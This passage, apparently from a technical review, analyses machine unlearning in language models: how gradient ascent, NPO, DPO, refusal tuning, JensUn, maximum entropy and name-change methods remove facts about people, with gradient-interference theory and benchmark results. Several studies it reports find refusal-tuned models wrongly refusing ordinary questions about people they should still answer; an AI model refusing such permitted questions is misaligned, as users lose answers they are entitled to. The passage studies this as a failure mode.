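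| 24 | 0.650 | 0.888 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.658 |

The fall for retained authors was 5% of the fall for the targets' facts after 12 steps, 31% after 24 and 49% after 60. Batch size stayed the same throughout, so a formula based on the starting gradients would have given one fixed ratio. Comparisons between batches of different sizes therefore need to use runs with similar amounts of forgetting.

Gradient ascent also pushes harder as a token's probability falls. The gradient of −log p is the gradient of −p divided by p, so the divisor alone makes the push 90 times stronger as the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01. Wang and colleagues removed 5% of TOFU's authors, or ten people, from Llama 2 and tracked the dot products between gradients over about 60 steps. The forget gradient's dot product with itself rose from near zero to about 350,000. Its dot product with the retain gradient followed a similar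 path on a similar scale, so the damage was about as large as the forgetting. Both were most extreme between steps 20 and 40. NPO avoids much of this growth because its push weakens.

Gradients can change in direction as well as length. In *UNO* (2025), a study of removal from generative models, the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients was about 0.8 before removal and fell as removal proceeded. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction.

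### Curvature and the interference theorem

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. Moving the weights a short way from the low point of the retain loss raises that loss a lot along a strongly curved direction but only a little along a flat one. The plain dot product doesn't account for this difference.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, prove a theorem that includes it. They compare the original model, θ*, with a model θᵣ retrained without the forget set. For a retained example with loss ℓ, the change is:

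ℓ(θᵣ) − ℓ(θ*) = ρ · ∇ℓ(θᵣ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_f(θᵣ) + O(ρ²)

Here ρ is the size of the forget set divided by the size of the retain set, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the retained example's loss, and ∇L_f is the average loss gradient over the forget set. H describes the curvature of the retain loss in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to overlap between the two gradients in flat directions than in strongly curved ones. The last term covers effects of order ρ², which are negligible when the forget set is much smaller than the retain set.

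The theorem describes perfect retraining, not a gradient ascent step, so it includes the loss of any knowledge about Nicholson that the model gained from pages about King. The main term is also additive, so the effect of removing 150 people is approximately the sum of 150 separate effects, which build up or cancel depending on their signs.

Huang and colleagues also work out which small update raises the retain loss least for a given amount of forgetting. It follows H⁻¹∇L_f instead of ∇L_f. Take two weights with a forget gradient of (1, 1) and a retain loss whose curvature is 9 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Moving each weight by 0.5 raises the forget loss by 1 and the retain loss by 1.25. Moving the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.9 raises the forget loss by the same amount but the retain loss by only 0.45.

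The proof assumes that the original model is at a local minimum of its training loss and that H has an inverse. Neither is certain for a large language model, and computing H for billions of weights is impractical. Huang and colleagues tested their method on computer vision models that perform several tasks with shared weights. They found that existing removal methods reduced performance on retained data by up to 25%. This supports the idea that shared weights cause interference, but it doesn't show how strongly removing facts about one person from a language model would interfere with removing facts about another.

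### Measurements on invented people

Several studies test parts of this account on language models, mostly with invented people. Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they measured dot products and performance in the same run. They taught the model ten facts about each target and asked it to forget only five. The other five became less likely at nearly the same rate as facts about retained authors, ending at a probability of 0.624, compared with 0.658 for the retained authors. After subtracting the general decline, they found almost no extra effect on the omitted facts in the gradients, so two facts about the same invented author were hardly more connected than facts about two different authors.

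A second run also trained the model to forget five facts per author that it had never learned. The gradients of these unknown facts overlapped with the retain gradient far more than those of the known facts did. The probability of the retained answers fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 in the first run, while the probability of the known facts meant to be forgotten ended only slightly lower than in the first run.

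Kim and colleagues then compared three ways of generating a forget set for 20 TOFU authors. For each one, they measured the cosine similarity between the retain gradient and the gradient of the facts the model had never learned.

| Forget set | Requested facts the model never learned | Cosine similarity with the retain gradient | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
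| RWKU's method | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The order matches the account's prediction, although three forget sets are a small test. This matters for corpus-free removal, where the model may write false statements about a target and then be trained on them. Training on those statements may remove nothing and still damage what the model knows about other people.

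These cosines are much higher than the 0.04 in the illustration, but they compare averages over whole sets of texts. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each person's gradient and leaves what the gradients share. If the gradients of every pair of people had a cosine similarity of 0.04, the average gradient of 20 targets and the average gradient of 180 retained people would have a cosine similarity of 0.63. The starting value of 0.8 in *UNO* also compares whole sets, so neither result implies that individual people have similar gradients.

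Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, found more spread between related facts. They invented 12 people with ten attributes each and wrote two linked facts per attribute, such as a patient's diabetes and the same patient's need for insulin. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 on both, gradient ascent on the first fact of each pair also reduced the model's recall of the second, until the effect levelled off. They attribute the spread to similar gradients, and suggest it stops because the gradient of a forgotten fact no longer shows where the model stored it. Removing both facts together made the model forget the first more completely than removing it alone, as a positive product would predict, but the joint run used twice as many question-and-answer pairs.

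This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who found no extra spread within an author. One explanation is that the linked facts in *UIPE* were much closer in meaning than two arbitrary facts about an author. Another is that the *UIPE* experiment tracked recall of the linked facts without subtracting the decline in recall of facts about people outside the forget set. Some of the apparent spread may therefore have been general damage.

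Data can be harder to remove when it is linked to data the model should retain. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on invented contracts between companies and people with random names. They then removed one contract at a time, either one whose two parties had signed many others or one with fewer links. Their score combines failures to forget with failures to retain, so lower is better. The highly linked contract scored worse in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method. With gradient ascent on Llama 2, for example, it scored 54.4 and the other contract scored 33.1.

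The one-step account explains only part of this result. It predicts more damage when a target overlaps with retained data, and removing the highly linked contract did damage retained knowledge more in 11 of the 15 combinations. But for gradient ascent on a single target without a retain loss, the formula has no term that would let retained data slow forgetting. On Llama 2, the model still reproduced 52% of the words in the correct answers about the highly linked contract and 27% for the other contract. The two contracts may have had gradients of different lengths, or the difference may have developed over many steps. The study didn't measure gradients.

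The same researchers found a much smaller effect for invented people. In TOFU, they compared removing an American author, who shared a country with eight others, with removing an author who was the only one from a country. The gradient ascent scores were 40.8 for the American author and 37.4 for the other. After the researchers added invented friendships and collaborations between American authors, the scores were 45.4 and 39.6.

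Gradients for images of people show a different pattern of signs. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on invented profiles and then measured gradients in the part of the model that processes images. Gradients for different forgotten people's images were similar to one another, but the average cosine similarity between forgotten and retained people's gradients was about −0.12. Their loss moves each image's internal representation toward a chosen point instead of making an answer less likely, so the negative sign doesn't mean that gradient ascent would protect the retained people. The forgotten people's gradients are similar partly because the method chooses those points so that all the images move in a similar direction.

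### Measurements on real facts

The evidence on real facts comes mainly from *model editing*, which replaces one fact with another instead of removing it. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) edited facts about popular real entities in Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, and the test was whether the model also changed the language he speaks. The higher the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts, the better an edit spread from one to the other, with a correlation of up to 0.85. This correlation is the main evidence behind the explanation in *UIPE*.

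The finding applies to facts that ought to change. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that the edit should have left alone, which are the ones that matter for locality. They also found that a statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so gradient similarity is evidently not the same as similarity of meaning. The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria".

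Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested gradient similarity as a predictor of side effects, using 1,000 pairs of facts per model and five editing methods. In Llama 3 8B, its rank correlation with the size of the side effects was between 0.31 and 0.47. A simpler measure, the similarity of the two facts' internal representations at one layer, had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.88. This doesn't quite test the one-step formula, because cosine similarity leaves out the lengths of the gradients, the side-effect scores measure size but not direction, and the editing methods don't take gradient ascent steps on the whole model. Still, the results suggest that gradients measured before an edit predict its side effects only roughly.

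Ordinary fine-tuning can also disturb real facts that are only distantly related to the one it changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, taught four models false versions of Wikipedia facts and tested other facts up to five links away. About 35% of previously correct answers became wrong even when the names had little in common, although the training data included 500 questions on other subjects. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were the most vulnerable. This would fit a shared component that is larger for popular subjects, but the researchers measured answers and did not compare gradients.

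*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured how far an edit to one subject would carry over to another in a given layer, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. For the Russian poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, the value in the first layer was above 0.95 in four models. But the overlap may have more to do with spelling than with the two men, because their names end in the same letters. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which also end in the same characters, scored 1.00 in one of the models. Across all the subjects tested, the values clustered around zero. The measure concerns an editing formula, so it can't be used in place of the dot product of two loss gradients.

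The pairs in Baser and colleagues' test come from a collection covering 6,140 subjects, and some probably link two real people. However, the reported correlations don't give the average dot product between people's gradients, which determines how quickly damage builds up in the illustration. For gradients of length 1 and a batch of 150, the ratio of damage to forgetting is 0.86 if the average is 0.04, and 0.38 if it is 0.004. Researchers could estimate the actual average by computing gradients for 150 of the people in RWKU and averaging the dot products over all 11,175 pairs.

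## How different training objectives behave on a batch

Gradient ascent sums every target's gradient at full strength throughout training. Some other objectives shrink a text's gradient as the model forgets it, and others train the model to produce a particular output instead of the facts. Both changes affect how training behaves as the batch grows.

### NPO

Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a text about a target, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. It starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The NPO loss for that text, as Singh and colleagues write it, is:

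F = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a positive setting. Since σ(−β · log r) equals 1/(1 + r^β), the loss simplifies to:

F = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

The rate at which F changes with log r is then:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

For gradient ascent this rate is always 1. An NPO step on n people is therefore a gradient ascent step in which each person's gradient has its own weight:

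θ′ = θ + η · (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ)

Every weight is 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. After that, each weight falls toward 0 as its text becomes less likely. Jin and colleagues leave out the factor 2/β, which changes the size of every gradient but not how the weights fall.

The push fades sooner on longer texts, because r compares whole texts. Suppose β is 0.1 and the training text is a 200-token biography. Once every token has become 10% less likely, w has fallen to 0.22. Once every token has become 20% less likely, w is 0.02, and training on that biography has almost stopped. For a one-token text, w would still be 0.78 after the probability had fallen from 0.9 to 0.01. With long texts, NPO can therefore stop pushing while the true fact is still the model's most likely answer. SimNPO, a variant that Singh and colleagues also tested, avoids this by dividing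 log p by the number of tokens. It also drops the comparison with the original model.

Separate weights should help with a batch because people the model has already forgotten stop contributing to the step, while those it still remembers contribute fully. But training on other targets also makes a target's text less likely. In the earlier illustration with 50 people, the first step raised each target's loss by 2.96η, of which 2.00η came from the part of the gradient that everyone shared. NPO's weight falls by the same amount whichever part raised the loss. In a large batch, NPO could therefore stop removing Stephen King because the model had become worse at writing biographies in general, before it had lost many facts specific to him.

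### DPO and refusal tuning

DPO trains on pairs of texts. In RWKU, each pair consists of a true description of the target and an invented one. If r₋ is the probability ratio for the true text and r₊ is the ratio for the invented one, the loss is:

F = −log σ(β · (log r₊ − log r₋))

A DPO step makes the invented text more likely and the true text less likely. Both gradients have the weight β/(1 + (r₊/r₋)^β), which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the invented text becomes more likely relative to the true text. If the two texts begin with the same words, such as "Stephen King was born in", the gradients for those words cancel exactly. DPO should therefore do less harm to ordinary language than gradient ascent.

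Every DPO pair rewards the model for making things up about a famous person, so a larger batch should strengthen that habit. The habit already spreads beyond the target when only one person is removed. In Jin and colleagues' single-target runs on Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, from 53.5 to 25.8. NPO made the model forget more about the targets but lowered the TriviaQA score only to 41.2.

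Refusal tuning uses the ordinary training loss on a refusal:

F = −log p(refusal | question about the target)

Each training step makes the refusal more likely after that question. The loss can't fall below zero, so training has a natural end and can't diverge as gradient ascent does. But the loss doesn't directly affect the model's ability to continue a sentence about King, which is probably why the model still gives the facts in response to fill-in-the-blank prompts.

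All the targets in a batch share the same small set of refusals, and often much the same questions, so their gradients should be very similar. The model should quickly learn to refuse, but it may learn to refuse every question about a person. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saw this in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* when they removed 2, 10 or 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors from Llama 2. The more authors they removed, the faster models trained to refuse lost the ability to answer questions about the remaining authors, even though training included a retain loss.

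The run with ten authors suggests why the retain loss didn't help. The probability of the correct answers about retained authors hardly changed, but the model refused to answer questions about them almost as often as questions about the targets. The probability measure is an average over all the words of an answer, given the correct words before each one, whereas a refusal only has to be the most likely option at the first word. The retain loss kept the correct answers likely but didn't do enough to stop refusals from becoming even more likely.

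Yuan and colleagues therefore replace the usual retain loss with an *answer preservation* (AP) loss. For a question about someone the model should remember, it is:

R = −(1/β) · log σ(−β · log(p(refusal) / p(answer)))

Each training step makes the answer more likely and the refusal less likely, weighted by 1/(1 + (p(answer)/p(refusal))^β). With β again at 0.1, the weight is 0.20 when the answer is a million times as likely as the refusal, 0.50 when they are equally likely, and 0.80 when the refusal is a million times as likely. The protection is therefore strongest where the model has begun to refuse wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call the combination with refusal tuning IDK+AP, where IDK stands for "I don't know".

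### JensUn and maximum entropy

JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, also trains the model to refuse, but with a gentler loss. It is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions P and Q are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of the distributions P and Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from M is the sum of P · log(P/M) over all possible tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when P and Q are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

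For the forget loss, P is the model's distribution for the next token, and Q puts all the probability on the next token of a fixed refusal, "No idea", repeated to match the length of the original text. For the retain loss, Q is the original model's distribution, so the model learns to behave as it did before rather than to reproduce the retain texts themselves.

Singh and colleagues prove how large a gradient each forget loss produces on the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities. If q is the probability the model gives to the refusal token, the absolute values of the gradient across all the logits add up to 2(1 − q) for the ordinary loss used in refusal tuning, and to q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) for the JSD.

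| Probability of the refusal token | Push from the ordinary loss | Push from the JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The ordinary loss has its largest gradient at the beginning, when the refusal is very unlikely. The retain loss has no gradient then, because the model hasn't changed yet, so nothing opposes the ordinary loss. The JSD's gradient starts very small, grows as the refusal becomes plausible, and then shrinks. By that time, the retain loss has begun to oppose it.

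The researchers' optimizer, AdamW, complicates this argument because it rescales updates, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small step. Their experiments still showed the predicted difference. They removed facts about five historical events from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using either the JSD or the KL divergence for both losses. Worst-case accuracy on the targets fell from 76% to 0% with the JSD and to 1% with KL. A judge then compared each altered model's responses with the original's, with a win rate of 0.5 meaning equally good. JensUn, the JSD version, scored 0.48, and the KL version scored 0.36. The KL version did more harm even with a lower learning rate.

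The JSD has an upper limit, so no text in a batch can add more than 0.69 per token to the forget loss, and one person who is hard to remove can't dominate it. As in refusal tuning, though, the model learns the same refusal for everyone and may also refuse questions it should answer. In the historical test, 4.2% of 4,000 answers to retained questions were refusals or repeated fragments of one. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions about the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

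Yuan and colleagues propose an objective without a refusal. Their *maximum entropy* (ME) loss pushes the model toward giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which is roughly how a model behaves before any training. For a vocabulary of K tokens, the loss at each position is:

KL(P ‖ U) = log K − H(P)

U is the uniform distribution and H(P) is the entropy of the model's distribution, a measure of its uncertainty. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model guesses at random. It is computed on the words of both the question and the answer. ME+GD, where GD stands for gradient descent, adds ordinary training on a retain set.

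The uniform distribution contains no facts about anyone and is the same end point for every target, so adding people doesn't introduce conflicting aims. It does give the model more examples of answering questions about people with noise. If training fully succeeds, a user who asks about a target will get random tokens, which Yuan and colleagues' forgetting score doesn't penalize.

### The name-change teacher

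Liu and colleagues, who built WPU, train the model to treat the target as a stranger. Their method extends *Who's Harry Potter*, a 2023 method that replaces a name in the training text and uses the original model's predictions for the altered text as a teacher. For a passage about the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, the WPU version has three steps:

1. Replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" with another name, such as "Paul Marston".
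2. Ask the original model to continue the passage using what it knows about Paul Marston, and record its probabilities for the next token.
3. Move any probability on the name "Paul Marston" back to "Wilhelm Wattenbach".

The researchers repeat these steps with 20 little-known names and average the results to form the teacher distribution T. They then train the model on the original passage with the loss KL(T ‖ P), where P is the distribution of the model being trained.

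The push on each token's logit is the teacher's probability minus the model's. Suppose the passage has reached "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in the town of". If the original model gives "Rantzau" a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the push is −0.59. One word earlier, both might give "of" a probability of 0.95, so there is no push on that word. Gradient ascent would make both words less likely. Matching the teacher also protects facts about other subjects on the page, because the teacher's predictions about Rantzau hardly depend on whose biography mentions it.

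Averaging over many names spreads the teacher's probability across many possible birthplaces. Liu and colleagues found that this made the trained model more likely to say it had no information about the target, although the training text was Wikipedia pages with no refusals. Changing the replacement name back to the target's name keeps the model talking about the target. When they left out this step and used famous replacement names, one model asked for the birth name of the actress Dany Robin gave Donald Trump's full name.

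For a batch, Liu and colleagues average the losses over all the targets. Every teacher distribution comes from the original model, so removing one person doesn't change what the model should learn about another. Two targets could still conflict if they appear on the same page. The method replaces only one name in each person's text, so King's page would train the model to keep information about Jack Nicholson that Nicholson's page would train it to lose. A developer could avoid this by replacing the names of all the targets in every text. The conflict would matter less for WPU's little-known people, who are probably seldom mentioned on one another's pages.

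### Ten to fifty people in RWKU

Jin and colleagues tested their batches of 10 to 50 famous people on Llama 3 8B. Gradient ascent began to collapse at 30 people. NPO and DPO left the scores for both targets and neighbours almost unchanged. Refusal tuning was the most stable, removing knowledge of the targets without much effect on neighbours.

Gradient ascent's collapse is expected, because its objective doesn't limit how far training pushes the model. Each run made two passes through the training text, so a batch of 30 people probably required about three times as many updates as a batch of 10. The extra updates gave gradient ascent more opportunity to push the model too far, and there was no retain set to limit this.

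The results for NPO and DPO are harder to interpret. To avoid collapse, Jin and colleagues used lower learning rates and fewer passes (two instead of three) for batches than for single-target removal, so a method that changes almost nothing may be unsuited to batches or may just need a higher learning rate.

Singh and colleagues' learning-rate tests on ten RWKU people favour the second explanation, at least for Phi-3 Mini. At their lowest rate, NPO reduced worst-case accuracy on fill-in-the-blank prompts only from 91.0% to 83.7%. At five times that rate, accuracy fell to 55.4%. DPO reached 78.9% at the lower rate and 48.2% at the higher one. But accuracy on neighbours also fell at the higher rate.

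Gradient ascent worked over a much narrower range of learning rates. At 3 × 10⁻⁸, worst-case accuracy on the same prompts was still 73.3%. At 7 × 10⁻⁸, it was 4.3%, and the model could no longer fill in any of the blanks about neighbours. A rate that is safe for one batch could therefore easily be too high for a slightly different one.

### Ten people under worst-case scoring

In their main comparison, Singh and colleagues used the same ten people and Phi-3 Mini, with five passes through the training text. The table gives worst-case accuracy for the targets and average accuracy for neighbours, in percent. Lower is better for targets and higher for neighbours, but the two scales are not comparable.

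| Method | Targets, blanks | Targets, questions | Neighbours, blanks | Neighbours, questions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.0 | 78.6 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 22.3 | 22.1 | 36.4 | 40.4 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 42.0 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 55.4 | 50.4 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 54.2 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 0.47 |
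| Refusal tuning | 89.1 | 74.8 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 16.3 | 6.1 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 0.52 |

Gradient ascent had the lowest scores on the targets only because the model collapsed. JensUn had the next lowest, and its model still wrote as well as the original. JensUn made the model forget far more than NPO did and harmed neighbours slightly less, but accuracy on neighbours still fell by about 18 percentage points on both types of prompt. Of the methods that didn't collapse the model, DPO did the most damage to neighbours and to response quality, as one would expect if the model had learned to make up answers in general.

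Training NPO for ten passes instead of five barely changed its scores on the targets, which ended at 53.0 for blanks and 52.7 for questions. With the same extra training, gradient ascent with a retain set improved from 22.1 to 9.2 on questions. NPO's lack of improvement is consistent with its shrinking weight.

The same experiment gives a rough measure of the ratio of damage to forgetting from the earlier illustration. Singh and colleagues recorded the model's loss on passages about the targets and on unrelated passages. The original model's losses were 218 and 205, and the table shows how much each method raised them.

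| Method | Rise for target passages | Rise for unrelated passages | Damage divided by forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4,217 | 3,365 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 8,042 | 2,658 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 30 | 29 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 338 | 306 | 0.91 |
| SimNPO | 149 | 45 | 0.30 |
| JensUn | 1,180 | 110 | 0.09 |

With NPO, unrelated passages became less likely almost as fast as passages about the targets. The decline on unrelated passages was about 0.9 times the decline on target passages at all three learning rates tested, so a lower rate reduced the damage only by reducing the forgetting. NPO avoids collapse by stopping sooner, and on this measure it was no more selective than gradient ascent. The result also supports the concern that a general decline in likelihood can turn off NPO's training signal before the model has lost the facts.

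The retain data may explain part of the difference between methods. SimNPO, JensUn and the second version of gradient ascent trained on full texts about ten other people, while NPO and DPO used templates supplied with RWKU. Adding the full texts to gradient ascent lowered its ratio from 0.80 to 0.33 without changing the forget loss. JensUn's ratio was much lower still with the same texts, so its own losses probably explain some of the improvement.

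### Refusal tuning in three studies

Refusal tuning looked like the best method for batches in Jin and colleagues' test, but it did almost nothing in Singh and colleagues' test, where worst-case accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 78.6% to 74.8%. Singh and colleagues' stricter scoring might explain the difference, since a refused question can often be reworded to get an answer.

The scoring is probably not the main reason. Singh and colleagues also scored their ten-person run with ROUGE-L, a more lenient measure, and refusal tuning still made little difference. It got 48.5 on blanks and 46.3 on questions, compared with 47.1 and 47.4 for the unaltered Phi-3 in Jin and colleagues' tests on 100 people. Refusal tuning had also failed on Phi-3 for one person at a time, moving the overall score on targets only from 51.8 to 51.7. Singh and colleagues kept RWKU's default learning rate for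 refusal tuning, although they adjusted the rate for most other methods. Their result shows that this setting doesn't work on Phi-3, but not what worst-case scoring would have found in Llama 3.

Yuan and colleagues' test on real people is a better check because they used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as Jin and colleagues. They removed 20 people in one batch. The forget set contained 20 questions about each person, with the model's own answers. They used another 20 people as the retain set for training, and a further 20 to test whether the model could still answer questions about others.

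| Objective | Utility on other people | Forgetting | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent + GD | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| NPO + GD | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| DPO + GD | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Refusal tuning + GD | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| ME+GD | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every column. The utility score is a harmonic mean of six measures, including word overlap, factual agreement with the correct answer and word variety. It falls to zero if any one of them does, so a score of 0.00 doesn't mean the model failed on all six. Yuan and colleagues found that the models trained with refusal tuning and DPO treated questions about other people almost the same as questions about the targets. DPO in this study used refusals, not invented facts, as the preferred answers.

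By contrast, Jin and colleagues found that refusal tuning was stable on up to 50 people. Training strength may explain much of the difference. When they removed one person at a time from Llama 3 with a higher learning rate, refusal tuning lowered the score on ordinary questions about neighbours from 85.3 to 45.6. The lower rate in their batch runs may have prevented a similar drop. The tests also differ. About half of RWKU's neighbour prompts are fill-in-the-blank sentences, which seldom trigger a refusal, and many concern films or places. Yuan and colleagues asked questions about other people, which are much more like the refusal training questions.

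The answer preservation loss solved most of the problem, raising utility on other people from 0.00 to 0.53 with almost no change in forgetting. Whether refusal tuning is safe for a batch therefore seems to depend heavily on the retain loss used with it.

ME+GD had the best forgetting score and lost very little on TriviaQA. As in the Phi-3 experiment, NPO forgot less than gradient ascent without protecting other people any better. Yuan and colleagues measured forgetting with the same questions they had used for training, so their scores don't show whether the model would reveal the facts in answer to a different question. ME+GD has not been tested on the paraphrases that made other removals look much less complete in RWKU.

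### Batches of 2, 20 and 100 little-known people

Liu and colleagues tested the name-change teacher on Llama 2 7B with batches of 2, 20 and 100 people from WPU. It was competitive on all five of their criteria, while each of the other methods was clearly weak on at least one. It also kept utility high without the retain set that gradient ascent and NPO used.

Gradient ascent often produced gibberish, even when a retain set was used. When asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist and historian, one model trained this way repeated the letter V. The NPO model started to describe Pope Benedict XVI. The name-change model with 20 replacement names replied that it could find no information on a person of that name.

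The researchers also trained a model to imitate one that had been instructed not to discuss the targets. As with refusal tuning, which this method resembles, the model forgot the targets well but wrongly refused many unrelated questions, even though training included unrelated questions with correct answers. They found a similar loss of utility when they trained a model to refuse and then used DPO to make it prefer refusals.

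For the batches of two, Liu and colleagues also give forgetting scores on an absolute scale, where 100 is best. The name-change teacher scored 86.4, NPO 79.9, and their version of the original *Who's Harry Potter* method 75.9. Gradient ascent scored 88.3, but mostly because the model produced gibberish, which doesn't reveal facts. Under the numerical-input attack, the score fell to 75.8 for the name-change teacher and to 60.1 for NPO. Using one replacement name instead of 20 gave nearly the same forgetting score, 87.1. The main benefit of more names was that the model invented fewer facts about the targets, especially in batches of two.

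JensUn, ME+GD and the name-change teacher each did well in the study that introduced it, but none of those studies included either of the other two methods. The studies also used different models, people and scoring, so their results don't show which method would work best on the same batch.

The WPU charts rank the methods within each batch size, but they don't show how the name-change teacher's performance changes as the batch grows. Each score is a percentage of the best method's score for that batch size, so a method could score 100 for both 2 and 100 people even if its actual performance had fallen by half.

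## Whether a batch is harder than one person at a time

Jin and colleagues tested batches of up to 50 people and concluded that removing a batch is much harder than removing one person at a time. Chen and colleagues came to a similar view from batches of up to 150. But the runs they compared also differed in ways other than the number of people.

"Harder" can also mean two things. The model may forget less about each target, or it may lose more of what it should keep. A developer can usually trade one for the other by changing how long the model trains, so both need to be measured in the same run.

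### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison removes the same people one at a time and as a batch, using the same model, questions and scoring. If the people differ, the result can look like an effect of batch size, because accuracy can fall further for a person about whom the model first answers nearly every question correctly than for one about whom it answers only half.

Training exposure is the number of times training passes over each person's texts. If exposure stays the same, removing a batch of 50 people takes about 50 times as many updates as removing one, the same as 50 separate removals. If the total number of updates stays fixed instead, each person gets a fiftieth of the training.

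Researchers should also tune separately for each batch size, trying the same number of settings each time. Reusing the old settings is a useful test of whether they carry over, but it doesn't answer whether a batch is harder than one person at a time.

One direct test would be to take 50 people from RWKU, remove each from a separate copy of the original model, remove all 50 together from another copy, and ask all 51 models the same questions. Repeating this at several learning rates would show how much damage each procedure does for a given amount of forgetting. None of the comparisons below does all of this.

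### One person against 150

The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used gradient ascent on Qwen3-VL 8B to remove 100 people one at a time and 150 people together. On text questions, the batch lowered scores less for targets and more for unrelated people. Single-target removal lowered the average score on targets from 0.778 to 0.524 and on unrelated people from 0.772 to 0.672. Batch removal lowered the score on targets from 0.777 to 0.593 and on unrelated people from 0.763 to 0.600.

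The table shows how far the scores fell for each type of prompt.

| Prompt | Targets, one at a time | Targets, 150 together | Unrelated people, one at a time | Unrelated people, 150 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 0.254 | 0.184 | 0.100 | 0.163 |
| Text blanks | 0.122 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Text adversarial | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| Image questions | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.131 | 0.130 |
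| Image blanks | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| Image adversarial | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.047 |

The model forgot less after batch removal than after single-target removal on all six types. Batch removal did more damage to the model's knowledge of unrelated people on four types, almost the same on image questions, and less on adversarial text prompts. The score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 0.900 to 0.894 after single-target removal and to 0.876 after batch removal.

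Both tests used the same model and types of prompt. The groups differed in size, but their starting scores on text questions were almost equal, so the model probably stored a similar amount of information per person in both groups. The batch result comes from a single run, though, so chance could have affected it more.

Weaker training is another possible explanation. If the batch run made fewer passes over each person's texts or used a lower learning rate, the model would have forgotten less for that reason alone. But weaker training should also have reduced the loss for unrelated people, and on text questions their loss was 63% larger than after single-target removal. Their loss was 39% as large as the targets' loss in the single-target runs and 89% as large in the batch. The shared-gradient account predicts a change in this direction.

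Removing one person caused damage of 0.100 to unrelated people, and removing 150 at once caused 0.163, or about 0.001 per person removed. The batch did more damage than a single removal, but only about 1.6 times as much. A comparison with 150 removals in sequence would be more useful to a provider.

### From 50 to 150 people

Chen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on batches of 50, 100 and 150. Each larger batch contains the smaller ones, so they argue that the changes come mainly from batch size rather than from who is in the batch. They conclude that larger batches cause more interference between targets.

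| People in the batch | Targets before | Targets after | Fall | Neighbours before | Neighbours after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.666 | 0.597 | 0.069 | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.085 | 0.655 | 0.583 | 0.072 |
| 150 | 0.777 | 0.593 | 0.184 | 0.752 | 0.585 | 0.167 |

The scores after removal are nearly the same for all three batches. The drop is much larger for 150 people because the starting score is much higher. If everyone has the same number of questions, the average starting score of the 50 people added last can be worked out from the totals:

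(150 × 0.777 − 100 × 0.680) / 50 ≈ 0.97

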